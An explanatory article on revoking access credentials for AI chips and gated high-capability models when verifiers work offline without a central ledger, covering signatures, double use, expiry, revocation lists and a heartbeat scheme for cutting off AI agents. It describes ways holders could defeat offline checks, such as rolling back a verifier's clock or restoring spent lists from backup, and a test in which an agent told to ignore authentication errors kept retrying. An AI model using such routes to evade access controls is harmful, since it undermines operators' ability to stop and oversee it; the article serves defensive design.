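# Revocable access credentials for AI compute and high-capability models without a central ledger

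## What an access credential is and what offline checking means

An access credential is signed data that shows its holder is entitled to use a resource. In AI, the resource is usually computing power or a model. A credential may let a company run specialised AI chips, or let a security team make requests that a model would refuse from the general public. AI companies already restrict their most capable systems this way, and policy researchers have proposed using credentials to govern chips too.

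An issuer sometimes has to revoke a credential, or end it before its stated limit, for example because a thief has copied it or a customer has resold it. Revocation is easy when every request passes through the issuer's own servers, but hard when the machine that checks the credential cannot contact the issuer. It is harder still when no shared record lists every use. Engineers have partial remedies, but each adds delay or reduces accountability or privacy.

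### Issuer, holder and verifier

The issuer grants access, the holder has it, and the verifier is the machine that checks it. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a working system in which a customer's program (the holder) obtains a signed statement of its identity from a cloud provider (the issuer) and sends it to the platform on which Anthropic runs its Claude models (the verifier). The platform checks the signature, compares the statement's contents with rules the customer has set, and returns a short-lived credential limited to that program's permissions. This makes Anthropic an issuer too, and the program attaches the new credential to its later requests.

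A token is a credential that can be used once or a fixed number of times. A licence is a credential issued for a particular chip or machine, which will not work without it. Either can include an allowance, which is the amount of use it permits, measured in time, requests, clock cycles or operations. Offline verification means checking a credential without contacting the issuer at that moment, though the verifier may well have heard from the issuer earlier.

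### Signatures, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

Digital signatures make offline verification possible. The issuer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one. It uses the private key to compute a signature *s* for a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then test *s* against *m*, and the test succeeds only if the owner of the private key signed exactly that message. If the holder changes "1,000 units" to "9,000 units", the test fails. The verifier needs an authentic copy of the public key, but an engineer can install it in advance, so the verifier can run the test without a connection.

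Most of the difficulty of offline revocation comes from two properties of signatures. A signature made on Monday still passes verification on Friday, even if the issuer has since decided to revoke the credential. An exact copy of the message and signature also passes.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. A licence can therefore identify a model file of several hundred gigabytes with a 32-byte string.

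A zero-knowledge proof lets a holder convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a holder can prove "I have this issuer's signature on a credential that has not expired" without showing the signature or the credential's serial number. Someone without such a signature has only a negligible chance of passing. Tokens that do not identify their holder depend on this or related techniques. However, a verifier that never sees the serial number cannot look it up on a list of revoked credentials.

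### Bearer credentials and bound credentials

A bearer credential works for whoever has the data. The common example is the API key, a string of characters that a customer's software sends to a model provider with each request. Anthropic's *Authentication* calls it a static secret and lists the lifetimes customers can choose when they create one: three hours, one day, seven days, thirty days, a custom period, or no expiry. An API key is a credential only in a loose sense, because an outsider could not verify it. Anthropic's customers can disable a key and later re-enable it, so the platform has to check its own record of the key's status, a lookup that signed data can avoid.

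A bound credential works only together with a secret that stays inside a particular device. OpenAI requires individuals who want its restricted cybersecurity access to have one in the form of a physical security key, whose private key nobody can copy, sync or back up to another device. At sign-in, the server sends a fresh random number and the device signs it, so a recording of one sign-in can't be used for another. When the user registers the device, it also supplies signed information about which device model it is. OpenAI uses this attestation, a statement signed by a chip about its identity, software or state, to check that the key is a qualifying physical one.

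Binding a credential to a device makes it hard to copy, as long as the hardware resists being opened. It doesn't stop the owner from lending out the device or using it for a forbidden purpose. Some systems tie only the issuing of the credential to the device. For example, Anthropic will issue an access credential to an iPhone or Mac app that proves through Apple's attestation service that it is a genuine installation. The credential expires after an hour.

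### Authentication, authorisation and payment

Authentication establishes who is asking, for example when someone signs in with a security key. Authorisation determines what that party may do, and payment determines who bears the cost. The three often occur in one transaction and are easy to confuse. In the console where businesses manage their use of Claude, Anthropic grants a whole organisation access to a restricted programme, but that access applies only in the workspaces to which an administrator assigns it. An employee with a valid key for another workspace is authenticated and pays the ordinary price, but still gets the ordinary refusals. OpenAI likewise states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee entry to its restricted programme.

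The distinction matters more when the verifier is offline, because signed data can carry an identity or a permission but not the current balance of an allowance, which changes after the issuer signs. An offline verifier can confirm that a laboratory was entitled to 1,000 units but cannot tell how many of them the laboratory used this morning in another building.

### Chips, hosted models and model copies

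A credential can give access to raw chips, to a model that somebody else hosts, or to a copy of a model on the holder's own machines. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) similarly sorts unsolved technical problems into those of compute, models and deployment. The problems it lists include enforcing restrictions on how people use compute, preventing the theft of models, and authorising dual-use capabilities (those that serve attack as well as defence) at the moment of use.

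*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes an operating licence for the chips themselves, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A hospital research centre, for example, might keep its computing cluster offline to protect patient records and have a technician bring in the renewed licence on a storage device once a month. The chips sit on the hospital's premises, but the manufacturer built the part that checks the licence.

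Customers must be able to reach the host to use a hosted model, so the failed connection must be a different one, such as the link between the host and the developer. Suppose a cloud company runs a developer's model in a regional data centre, and a cable fault cuts the region off from the developer for six hours. Local customers can still send requests. The data centre has to decide whom to serve, and with which safeguards, from the credentials customers present and any lists it last received.

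A model copy might run on an electricity company's servers, inside a control network with no outside connection. The company then owns the machine that checks the credential, so it can delete the check and keep the model unless some hardware prevents it. A freely downloadable model is the extreme case. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release of one in July 2025, he wrote that it could not be taken back once released, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

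### Offline is not the same as having no ledger

A verifier that cannot reach the issuer cannot check whether a credential has been revoked. If verifiers cannot reach one another, none of them can tell whether another has already accepted the same token. Spending a token more than once is called double use. Each verifier keeps a spent list of the tokens it has accepted, but this list detects only repeat uses at that verifier.

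The absence of a central ledger is a separate matter. A central ledger is one shared, ordered record of all credentials or uses that every verifier consults. It is central because all verifiers rely on the same sequence of entries, regardless of who keeps it, so a blockchain with copies on thousands of computers counts as one.

These conditions can occur separately. If a building loses its internet connection, ten verifiers inside it can still compare lists of spent credentials with each other, even though they can't reach the issuer. Ten verifiers in ten cities might each have a connection to the issuer but none to each other. A ledger can also exist but be unreachable, so a verifier that has to decide immediately can't use it.

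An issuer's private database is not a shared ledger, because other companies' verifiers do not consult it and its owner can alter it without telling anyone. A system can therefore lack a central ledger and still need a constant connection, which is roughly how the large AI companies' services work. Doing without a ledger is easy if the verifier can stay online, but difficult if it must also keep working when it can reach neither the issuer nor other verifiers.

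### Gated access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their strongest models to the public with safeguards, and let vetted users work with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) described this as a shared strategy of selective access.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two restricted tiers, Blue and Red, which the company announced in August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September, with standard safeguards, and the model refuses less for organisations with Red approval. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra, the frontier model that OpenAI has released since. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include its restricted Mythos models. Anthropic states in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 and the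 public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna; generally none of this on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
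| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids; review together with the US government |

The credential mostly changes which safeguards the company's servers apply to a request. Nobody receives a file, and approval alone doesn't turn on the lighter safeguards. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for instance, an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen people, who then turn it on before making a request.

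The identity checks are extensive. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, use stricter account security with a physical key, and verify their identity. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks businesses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Organisations with Red approval must enforce single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a government photo ID from individuals, and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the documents and selfies, which Anthropic says it can view when needed but does not store itself. Anthropic's public statements are not fully consistent about who is eligible. Its Mythos page refers to vetted organisations, while the programme's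 rules open the lowest tier, which includes Mythos, to individuals.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under a separate rule, an organisation that exceeds its cap of 75 or 25 console users loses the programme in every workspace until it is back under the limit. At OpenAI, an individual who disables the required account security can lose approval and must then verify again and reapply, even after correcting the setting. OpenAI has also removed access from a group of Blue users because of a fault in its own verification process, for which it apologised.

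It is less clear how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to about 15 minutes for a change to an API project and about 10 for a change to a workspace, but those figures are for settings that customers control. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages give a time for a withdrawal that the company itself orders. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic warns customers who use its models through a cloud provider, Amazon Bedrock, that changes can take some time to reach the account.

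Both programmes depend throughout on online accounts with the developer or a cloud partner, and neither company describes a credential that would work without one. Anthropic is also moving away from long-lived secrets. Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will permit none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off. The drawback of this control is that the provider knows who its users are and can watch what they do. Mythos models have 30 days of data retention by default.

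An issuer that also controls the servers can cut off many users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos that month. On 12 June, according to Red Hot Cyber, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only security programme. A US export-control action caused the suspension, and GovCon Wire relays a report that even parts of the National Security Agency lost access. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. If the 200 firms had held copies on their own machines, Anthropic's decision alone would not have stopped any of them from using the model.

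### A laboratory with ten sites

A small example illustrates most of the problems of offline revocation. A laboratory receives 1,000 units of access, usable at any of its ten sites. Each unit is one hour on one AI chip, though it could equally be a batch of requests to a model. Every site has a verifier, which holds the issuer's public key and its own spent list. The sites synchronise at midnight by merging their spent lists and collecting any revocations from the issuer. For the rest of the day, no site can reach the issuer or another site, and there is no central ledger.

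The issuer could sign 1,000 separate tokens, one credential with an allowance of 1,000 units, or ten credentials of 100 units that each work at a single site. Suppose the issuer signs separate tokens and revokes a stolen batch at nine in the morning, but the sites don't receive the revocation until midnight. The exposure is the most use that a revoked or copied credential can still get before every verifier refuses it. Here, it is how much the thief can obtain before midnight.

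At noon the thief presents a token at site 3 and a copy at site 7. Each verifier finds that the signature is valid, the date is within the permitted range, and the serial number is not on its own spent list or the lists merged the night before. Both sites accept the token, and they discover the double use twelve hours later, when they next merge their lists.

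## Why an offline verifier cannot always refuse in time

In the laboratory example, sites 3 and 7 both followed their rules and still accepted the same stolen token. Neither site had the information it needed to refuse, so better software at the sites would not have helped. A verifier can lack this information because a revocation hasn't reached it, or because the holder has shown copies of a token in two places.

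### A revocation that has not arrived

A verifier can use only the data the holder presents, the records it has stored, and its clock. On one possible morning at site 3, the issuer has revoked nothing. On another, the issuer revoked the credential at nine, but the message can't get through. At ten o'clock on either morning, the holder presents the same signed data, the site's clock shows the same time, and its records are the same because no message has arrived to change them.

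A machine that follows fixed rules gives the same answer to the same inputs, so Site 3 must accept on both mornings or refuse on both. If it accepts, it serves a revoked holder on one morning, and if it refuses, it turns away a holder in good standing on the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the odds of acceptance would be the same on both mornings.

This follows from a well-known result in distributed computing. In 2000 the Berkeley computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee three properties at once: consistency (every answer reflects the latest change), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (both hold even when the network splits into parts that can't exchange messages). Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, with much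 the same argument. They divide a network in two and assume that every message between the halves is lost. Someone writes a new value in one half, and someone later reads the value in the other. To the machines in the second half, this is "indistinguishable" from a case in which nobody wrote anything, so they return the old value. In the laboratory, the revocation is the write and site 3's check is the read.

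Gilbert and Lynch also proved a version in which every machine has a timer that runs at the same rate, and any message that arrives does so within a known time. The result still holds, because a disconnected site receives nothing from the issuer whether or not a credential has been revoked. With a timer, site 3 can send the issuer a query, wait as long as a reply could take, and conclude that it has lost its connection. It then knows that it may have missed a revocation, but not whether it has. Site 3 can use its clock only to enforce decisions that the issuer made before the connection failed, such as an expiry date.

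The designer still has some choice over what happens during an outage. *CAP Twelve Years Later* (Brewer, 2012) argues that designers who plan explicitly for partitions can get some consistency and some availability. Site 3 might serve everyone for the first hour and then stop, or keep serving small jobs and refuse large ones. The right policy depends on whether a wrong refusal or a wrong acceptance is worse. A wrong refusal at a hospital's research cluster wastes a day of work, while a wrong acceptance for a model that can write working exploits could do far more harm.

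### Making the holder bring fresh proof

The argument assumes that the holder presents the same data on both mornings. One way around it is to have the holder present new data on the second morning. Site 3 may have no connection, but the engineer at its door might have a working phone that could fetch the new data.

Asking the engineer to report any revocation would be useless. Bui and Aura (2016) point out in *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* that holders choose what to present and can leave out whatever would cause a refusal. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022) likewise treats holders as unreliable sources on their own revocation, because reporting it is against their interest. The site should instead demand a recent statement, signed by the issuer, that the credential is still good, and refuse anyone who can't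 produce one. The site can then tell the two mornings apart, because the issuer will no longer sign that statement after nine o'clock.

This works, but the holder now needs the connection that the verifier lacked, so the site refuses an honest engineer who has no signal. A statement the issuer signed at 8:55 also looks the same at 9:30, even if the issuer has revoked the credential since. If site 3 accepts statements up to an hour old, a revoked holder can keep using the credential for almost an hour. The site could close most of this gap by generating a random number and requiring the issuer to sign it on the spot. But it would then be consulting the issuer through the engineer's phone, so the verification would no longer be offline.

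Researchers on digital identity have found the same limit. *SoK* (2024), a survey of systems in which people hold their own signed credentials, finds that a verifier without access to a status list can't confirm that a credential is currently valid, and that expiry is probably the only option left. In *PRETTINESS* (2026), a design for managing such credentials privately, the verifier learns whether a credential had been revoked when the verifier last requested an update.

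### One token at two sites

Even if the issuer never revokes a token, someone can copy it and use it at both site 3 and site 7. Each site's inputs are the same whether or not a copy has gone to the other. Each site has to accept an honest holder's first use, so both accept.

Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues describe this problem for digital cash issued by a central bank in *Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*. An offline shopkeeper can confirm that a token is genuine but not that it is unspent, which, they write, makes double spending "trivial".

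Fresh proof from the issuer doesn't solve this, because the holder can copy the token together with a signed statement that it was unspent at noon. To prevent that, the statement would have to name the one site that may accept the token, and then the issuer might as well put the name in the token.

### Four responses to copying

The simplest response is to name the site in the token in advance. If a token names site 3, site 7 rejects it. Site 3 rejects a second copy because its own spent list covers every use of the tokens that name it. The sites don't need to exchange messages, but they must not lose entries from their lists. If a technician restores site 3 from yesterday's backup, the site will again accept tokens that were already spent today.

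*Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to anonymous electronic cash. Dispensing machines collect coins from the bank in advance, so users can still withdraw money when the bank is out of reach. The bank can limit how fast each machine draws coins. A coin is about one kilobyte, so a machine can hold a large stock. However, the bank assigns each coin to a dispensing machine, not to the merchant who will accept it, so a user can still spend one coin at two merchants. A dishonest machine can also issue one coin to two users. The bank discovers either kind of cheating only when merchants deposit the coins.

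A second response is to rely on tamper-resistant hardware. Androulaki and colleagues give each user a secure element, a protected chip of the kind found in smart cards, which deletes a token as soon as the user spends it. The record of spending travels with the token, so the shops don't need to communicate. In their tests, a smart card authorised a payment in under 400 milliseconds. The protection fails if someone extracts the chip's secrets, because they can then spend copies of the token everywhere. The researchers expect the cost of such an attack to keep it rare, and compare the chip to the hologram on a banknote.

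The verifiers can also accept every valid token and look for double use later, when they compare records. This deters people whom the issuer can identify and punish. Androulaki and colleagues doubt that it would stop a state that wanted to damage a currency, so they combine it with the hardware. Late detection is also less useful for computing power than for money, because a bank can try to recover money from a cheat, but nobody can undo a finished training run.

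The last response is to make the token a quantum state, which the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying perfectly. Ordinary data centres have no equipment to store or check such tokens.

### How much use can slip through

If a verifier can't always refuse in time, the practical question is how much it can wrongly accept. Let *V* be the number of disconnected verifiers and *A* the allowance that each one's records show as unspent. Let *r* be the maximum rate of use at each verifier, and *T* the time until the credential expires or the verifiers synchronise. One verifier can supply at most *r* × *T* in that time, and it will stop sooner if it reaches *A*. The exposure across all the verifiers is therefore at most

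*V* × min(*A*, *r* × *T*).

In the laboratory, *r* is the number of chips at a site, and *T* is the 15 hours from the revocation at 9 a.m. to midnight. The table gives the bound for all ten sites, assuming nobody has used any units yet.

| Units each site will honour | Chips per site | Hours to synchronisation | Maximum exposure in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 or more | 15 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 3,000 |
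| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 1,000 |

In the worst case, a thief can use ten times what the issuer authorised, because each of the ten sites honours the full 1,000 units with no record of use at the others. Assigning 100 units to each site lowers the maximum to 1,000, because copying a credential no longer multiplies the allowance. The revocation doesn't arrive any sooner, though, and a thief with all ten credentials could still use all 1,000 units before midnight.

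Dividing the units among sites can leave some unused at one site when another needs them. Suppose site 3 needs 250 units today and site 7 needs none. Site 3 has to stop at 100, while another 100 sit unused at site 7. The issuer could compromise by assigning 150 units to each site, which would let site 3 use more but raise the maximum total to 1,500. Banks accept a similar risk when they let a disconnected cash machine pay out small sums and later charge customers who overdraw.

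*T* is the least reliable number in the formula, because a thief who can cut a cable can delay synchronisation. Gilbert and Lynch define a weaker form of consistency that limits how long old data can survive, but the limit applies only after messages have gone through without loss for long enough, so it doesn't limit the outage itself. To put a firm limit on *T*, the credential must expire or the site must stop serving when it misses a synchronisation. Otherwise the only bound is *V* × *A*, and a credential with no allowance has no bound.

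### What a ledger adds

With a central ledger, the laboratory would not have to strand any units. Each site would record a use in the ledger before accepting it, and the sites would honour only the first 1,000 entries. The ledger gives the sites an agreed order of uses, which, according to Bui and Aura, makes it easy to decide which of several conflicting transactions should succeed. Verifiers can also check the ledger for revocations themselves, so a holder can't hide one by leaving it out.

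All of this depends on reaching the ledger at the moment of use. In Bitcoin, as Bui and Aura explain, the standard way to check that people have money is to have them make a payment and confirm that it has entered the blockchain. A disconnected site can't do that. It could keep a copy of the ledger, as in one identity system that *Are We There Yet?* (2025) describes, but then it has to decide whether the copy is recent enough. If a revocation is missing from an old copy, site 3 is no better off than it was without a ledger. When the site reconnects, the ledger can establish an official order for the two uses of a stolen token, but by then the chips at both sites have done the work.

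### When verifiers need an agreed order

Even connected verifiers don't always need a ledger. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proves that if each account has only one owner, preventing double spending doesn't require everyone to agree on the order of all transactions. Many designers of digital currencies had assumed that it did.

Their measure comes from the theory of consensus, the task of getting several machines with different proposals to settle on one, even if some of the machines crash. The consensus number of a shared object, such as a set of accounts, is the largest number of machines that can always reach consensus using objects of that kind and ordinary shared memory. A set of accounts with one owner each has consensus number 1, so it requires no agreement between machines.

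The owner's machine reads all the transfers so far, adds what has come in, subtracts what has gone out, and posts a new withdrawal if the balance covers it. Other people may pay into the account between the check and the withdrawal, but nobody else can take money out, so the balance will still cover the withdrawal.

If *k* machines can withdraw from the same account, the consensus number rises to *k*. Part of the proof uses the account to choose one machine. With three machines and a balance of 6, machine 1 tries to withdraw 5, machine 2 tries 4, and machine 3 tries 3. Any two of these amounts add up to at least 7, so only the first attempt can succeed, and the remaining balance equals the number of the machine that made it. Every machine can read the balance and adopt that machine's proposal. Since a shared account lets its owners reach agreement, it must be at least as hard to build as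 a system for reaching agreement.

A single credential for 1,000 units that works at any of the ten sites is like an account with ten owners. Splitting it into ten credentials for 100 units, one per site, is like giving each site its own account. If site 3 runs short, site 7 can sign over 60 of its units without the other eight sites having to agree on the order of this transfer relative to others.

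The sites still have to communicate. The proof assumes a shared memory that every machine can read at any time, which a disconnected site lacks. For machines that send messages and may cheat, Guerraoui and colleagues use a form of broadcast in which all honest machines accept a given sender's messages in the same order. In the version they outline for shared accounts, the sender must first collect acknowledgements from more than two thirds of the machines.

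With ten sites, a transfer needs acknowledgements from seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four sites, so if no more than three sites are dishonest, at least one shared site is honest. That site won't acknowledge two conflicting transfers, so site 7 can't give the same 60 units to both site 3 and site 5. But if sites 3 and 7 can reach only each other, they can't collect seven acknowledgements, and site 3 has to trust that site 7 hasn't given the units to another site.

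The result can make connected systems faster. In a preliminary test with up to 100 machines, the broadcast method handled between 1.5 and 6 times as many transfers as a method based on consensus. The payment systems Sui and Zef already use the result to process independent accounts without a global order, according to *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (Cachin, Lehnherr and colleagues, 2026). Cachin and colleagues also show that hiding the spender need not require much more coordination. The consensus number rises only from 1 to 2 in designs that mark each spent account with a nullifier, a number that doesn't reveal whose account it was.

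Revocation needs more agreement than single-owner payment. *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) compares lists of people who may have access with lists of people who may not. The allow list has consensus number 1, because newly approved people can wait without harm until their approval reaches every verifier. The deny list has a consensus number equal to the number of verifiers. The difference comes entirely from the requirement that once any verifier has refused a revoked credential, no verifier may accept it.

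The laboratory doesn't need consensus if it drops that requirement and lets site 7 accept a credential that site 3 already refuses. Its exposure then depends on how long the disagreement lasts. Even the strict requirement sets no deadline for the first refusal. *Auditable Shared Objects* (2025) defines a deny list on which only a finite number of checks may succeed after a revocation, but that number could be very large.

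The laboratory also needs a rule for work that overlaps with a revocation. *GUARDTs* (2026), which designs access control for data that many machines copy and edit without a central server, concludes that revocation needs more nuanced rules for concurrent reads and writes. If site 7 starts a job at ten and hears at midnight that the issuer revoked the credential at nine, the rule must determine whether the site deletes the results, bills the holder or lets the job finish.

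## Expiry, renewal and revocation lists

An issuer can end a credential early in two ways. In passive revocation, it issues credentials with short lifetimes and stops renewing the one it wants to end. In active revocation, it sends verifiers a signed notice that the credential is no longer valid. If a connection breaks, a site that depends on renewals eventually turns everyone away, including honest holders, while one that depends on notices keeps serving everyone, including anyone using a stolen credential. An issuer can combine the two methods, so that the expiry date limits how long a stolen credential works and a notice, if it arrives, ends access sooner.

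### Choosing a lifetime

Suppose site 3 of the laboratory has 20 chips and a credential with an expiry date but no cap on units. The site fetches a replacement each time half the credential's lifetime has passed, so while it is connected it always holds a credential with at least half its lifetime left.

| Lifetime | Renewals in 30 days | Most chip-hours after the issuer stops renewing | Service lost in a 6-hour outage | Service lost in a 3-day outage |
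|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,440 | 20 | 5 to 5.5 hours | 71 to 71.5 hours |
| 1 day | 60 | 480 | None | 48 to 60 hours |
| 30 days | 2 | 14,400 | None | None |

A licence lifetime of one day is a reasonable compromise for this site, but it would not work for the hospital research centre, where a technician carries in a new licence once a month. The hospital needs a lifetime somewhat longer than a month so that one late visit doesn't stop the cluster.

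Short lifetimes also make sites depend on the issuer's servers staying up. If those servers fail for two hours, every site with one-hour credentials stops, even though the issuer has revoked nothing and the sites' own connections work.

A short credential lifetime limits the damage from a theft nobody has noticed. A July 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, gives this as the reason programs in data centres replace their keys so often. The short lifetime helps only if the thief can't renew the credential, so the issuer should bind it to the holder's device.

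Some issuers of short-lived certificates publish no revocation notices. Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024), in *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, explain that such a certificate expires before anyone could detect a problem, report it and distribute the news.

Websites are the largest working example of the move to shorter lifetimes. A website's certificate is signed data that ties the site's name to a public key. In August 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. By then the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, had adopted a schedule that lowered the maximum to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Recent changes by the forum and by Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, fundamentally affect how people use and trust certificates, according to APNIC's *Revocation of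 X.509 certificates* (2026).

Issuers sign tens of millions of web certificates a day, so automatic renewal works at scale. But renewal is easy for websites because they are already online, and their success is weak evidence that it would work for a cluster that its owner keeps disconnected. A 200-day limit is also far too long to replace revocation, since a thief could use a stolen key for more than six months.

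### Heartbeats for AI agents

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) presents a prototype that uses extremely short credential lifetimes for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Suppose one agent starts 50 others to repair a company's software and gives each a longer-lived credential that lasts an hour. If the first agent starts writing faulty code and the operator shuts it down, the other 50 can keep working until their credentials expire. Deochake puts the usual lifetime at 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens in OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving programs access to online services.

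In Deochake's design, a child agent's credential works only with a recent signed message, called a heartbeat, showing that the parent agent is still running. The design divides time into numbered epochs, with a recommended length of ten seconds each.

1. The parent derives a key for each child and issues the child a credential. The credential includes a hash of the parent's heartbeat public key and the child's identifier. Verifiers store the heartbeat public key while they still have a connection.
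2. In each epoch, the parent signs a hash of its heartbeat public key and the epoch number. It sends the result, about 168 bytes, to its children.
3. When a child asks for access, the verifier sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the epoch number and the parent's signature, and returns everything with its credential.
4. The verifier works out the current epoch from its own clock and refuses if the heartbeat is more than three epochs old. It then checks the parent's signature, the hash in the credential and the child's signature.

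If the parent stops during epoch 100, its last heartbeat still passes in epochs 101, 102 and 103, and fails when epoch 104 begins. The children therefore lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. In general, the limit is *W* + *Δ* + *ε*, where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *Δ* is the length of an epoch and *ε* is the largest difference between the clocks. This works without messaging the children or relying on their cooperation. Any agents the children have started also lose access, although each extra level gives the verifier more signatures to check.

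Deochake tested the design on a single Apple M2 computer, partly with real agents that ran OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model.

| Test | Limit in seconds | Measured in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second epochs | 40 | 39.2 |
| 2-second epochs | 8 | 7.8 |
| Three levels of agents | 8 | 8.16 |
| Five working agents | 20 | 11.9 |
| 49 agents on four levels | 20 | 16.0 |

Deochake counts the three-level test as passed, although it ran 0.16 seconds over the limit. The excess may only be measurement delay, but a proven limit shouldn't need that allowance. In the test with five working agents, the agents made 48 more tool requests after the parent stopped, and no later request succeeded. With hour-long tokens, they made 175 in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. In another test, an agent given a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, and the verifier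 refused all ten attempts.

The headline 90-fold improvement is an hour divided by 40 seconds. Compared with the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

A more serious limitation for disconnected sites is that the heartbeat has to reach the holder. If the parent runs outside site 3 and the cable breaks at nine, honest agents at the site stop within a minute. If the parent runs inside the site, they can continue, but the operator has to reach the parent to stop it. Deochake suggests signing heartbeats for future epochs. To keep site 3 working from nine until midnight, the parent would have to hand out 15 hours of heartbeats, and a revoked agent could use the same 15 hours, which is the same trade-off as for any other lifetime.

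The design is also weaker at cutting off a single child. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that child while still sending them to its siblings. But every child of a parent receives the same heartbeat, so the excluded child can get a copy from a sibling and pass all the checks in step 4. If someone steals the parent's heartbeat key, they can keep signing heartbeats until the verifiers learn of the theft over the network. Deochake assumes that a protected chip holds this key.

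### When the clock is wrong

A verifier that relies on expiry dates or heartbeats needs a correct clock instead of a connection. Deochake's figures put the drift of an ordinary quartz clock at about 1.7 seconds a day. That adds up to less than a minute over 30 days, which hardly matters for a monthly licence but would more than double the 40-second limit.

A slow verifier clock is more dangerous than a fast one. In Deochake's tests, revoked agents kept access for 70 seconds instead of 40 when the clock ran 30 seconds slow. When it ran 30 seconds fast, the extra access fell to zero, but with any faster clock the verifier would also refuse honest agents.

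The verifier also has to reject heartbeats with an epoch number later than the current one. Deochake's published procedure checks only whether a heartbeat is too old, although the tested software also rejects future ones. The second check is necessary because the design includes an optional shutdown message, which is a signed heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. A verifier that checked only for age would treat that message as fresh forever.

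These tests deal with clocks that are wrong by accident, but an owner who controls the verifier can also set its clock back on purpose. If a licence expired on 31 October, the owner could set the date to 15 October every morning and never renew it. The verifier can store the latest time it has seen and refuse to run with an earlier one, but the owner might stop the clock or restore an older stored time from a backup. Tamper-resistant hardware would have to protect both the clock and the stored time. The rule also means that if the clock jumps to 2030 by mistake, the verifier will reject every current credential until someone resets it.

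A verifier can check the time by sending a random number to a trusted server, which signs it together with the current time. A disconnected verifier can't do this, but it can use the dates on other signed data. A revocation list that the issuer signed on 20 October proves that the date is at least 20 October. The list doesn't show how much later it is, and an owner who wants to keep the verifier's clock behind can withhold newer lists.

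A counter can replace the clock. In a version that Deochake tested for isolated networks, the parent numbers its heartbeats and the verifier stores the last number it accepted. The verifier accepts a new heartbeat only if its number is one to three higher than the stored number.

Deochake calculates a limit of 30 seconds for this version, assuming heartbeats arrive in order, but the rule itself doesn't measure time. If a revoked child has saved heartbeat 101 and the verifier has seen nothing newer, the child can use it a week later. An outage can also lock out an honest child. If the parent reaches 105 while the verifier is still at 100, the verifier will refuse every new heartbeat until someone resets its counter. A counter is better suited to limiting the amount of use, as in proposed chip licences that meter computation, than to enforcing a deadline.

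### Revocation lists

Active revocation usually uses a list. The issuer signs a dated file listing the serial numbers of all revoked credentials, and verifiers download it when they can. A verifier can then check credentials offline against its own copy.

The verifier needs a rule for old copies of a revocation list. Deochake's comparison assigns one kind of list an unlimited delay during an outage, which assumes the verifier keeps using its old copy indefinitely. The verifier could instead stop serving anyone once its copy is a day old. Its exposure and lost service would then be much like those of a one-day credential, but with less work for the issuer, which for 10,000 holders would sign and send one list a day instead of renewing 10,000 credentials.

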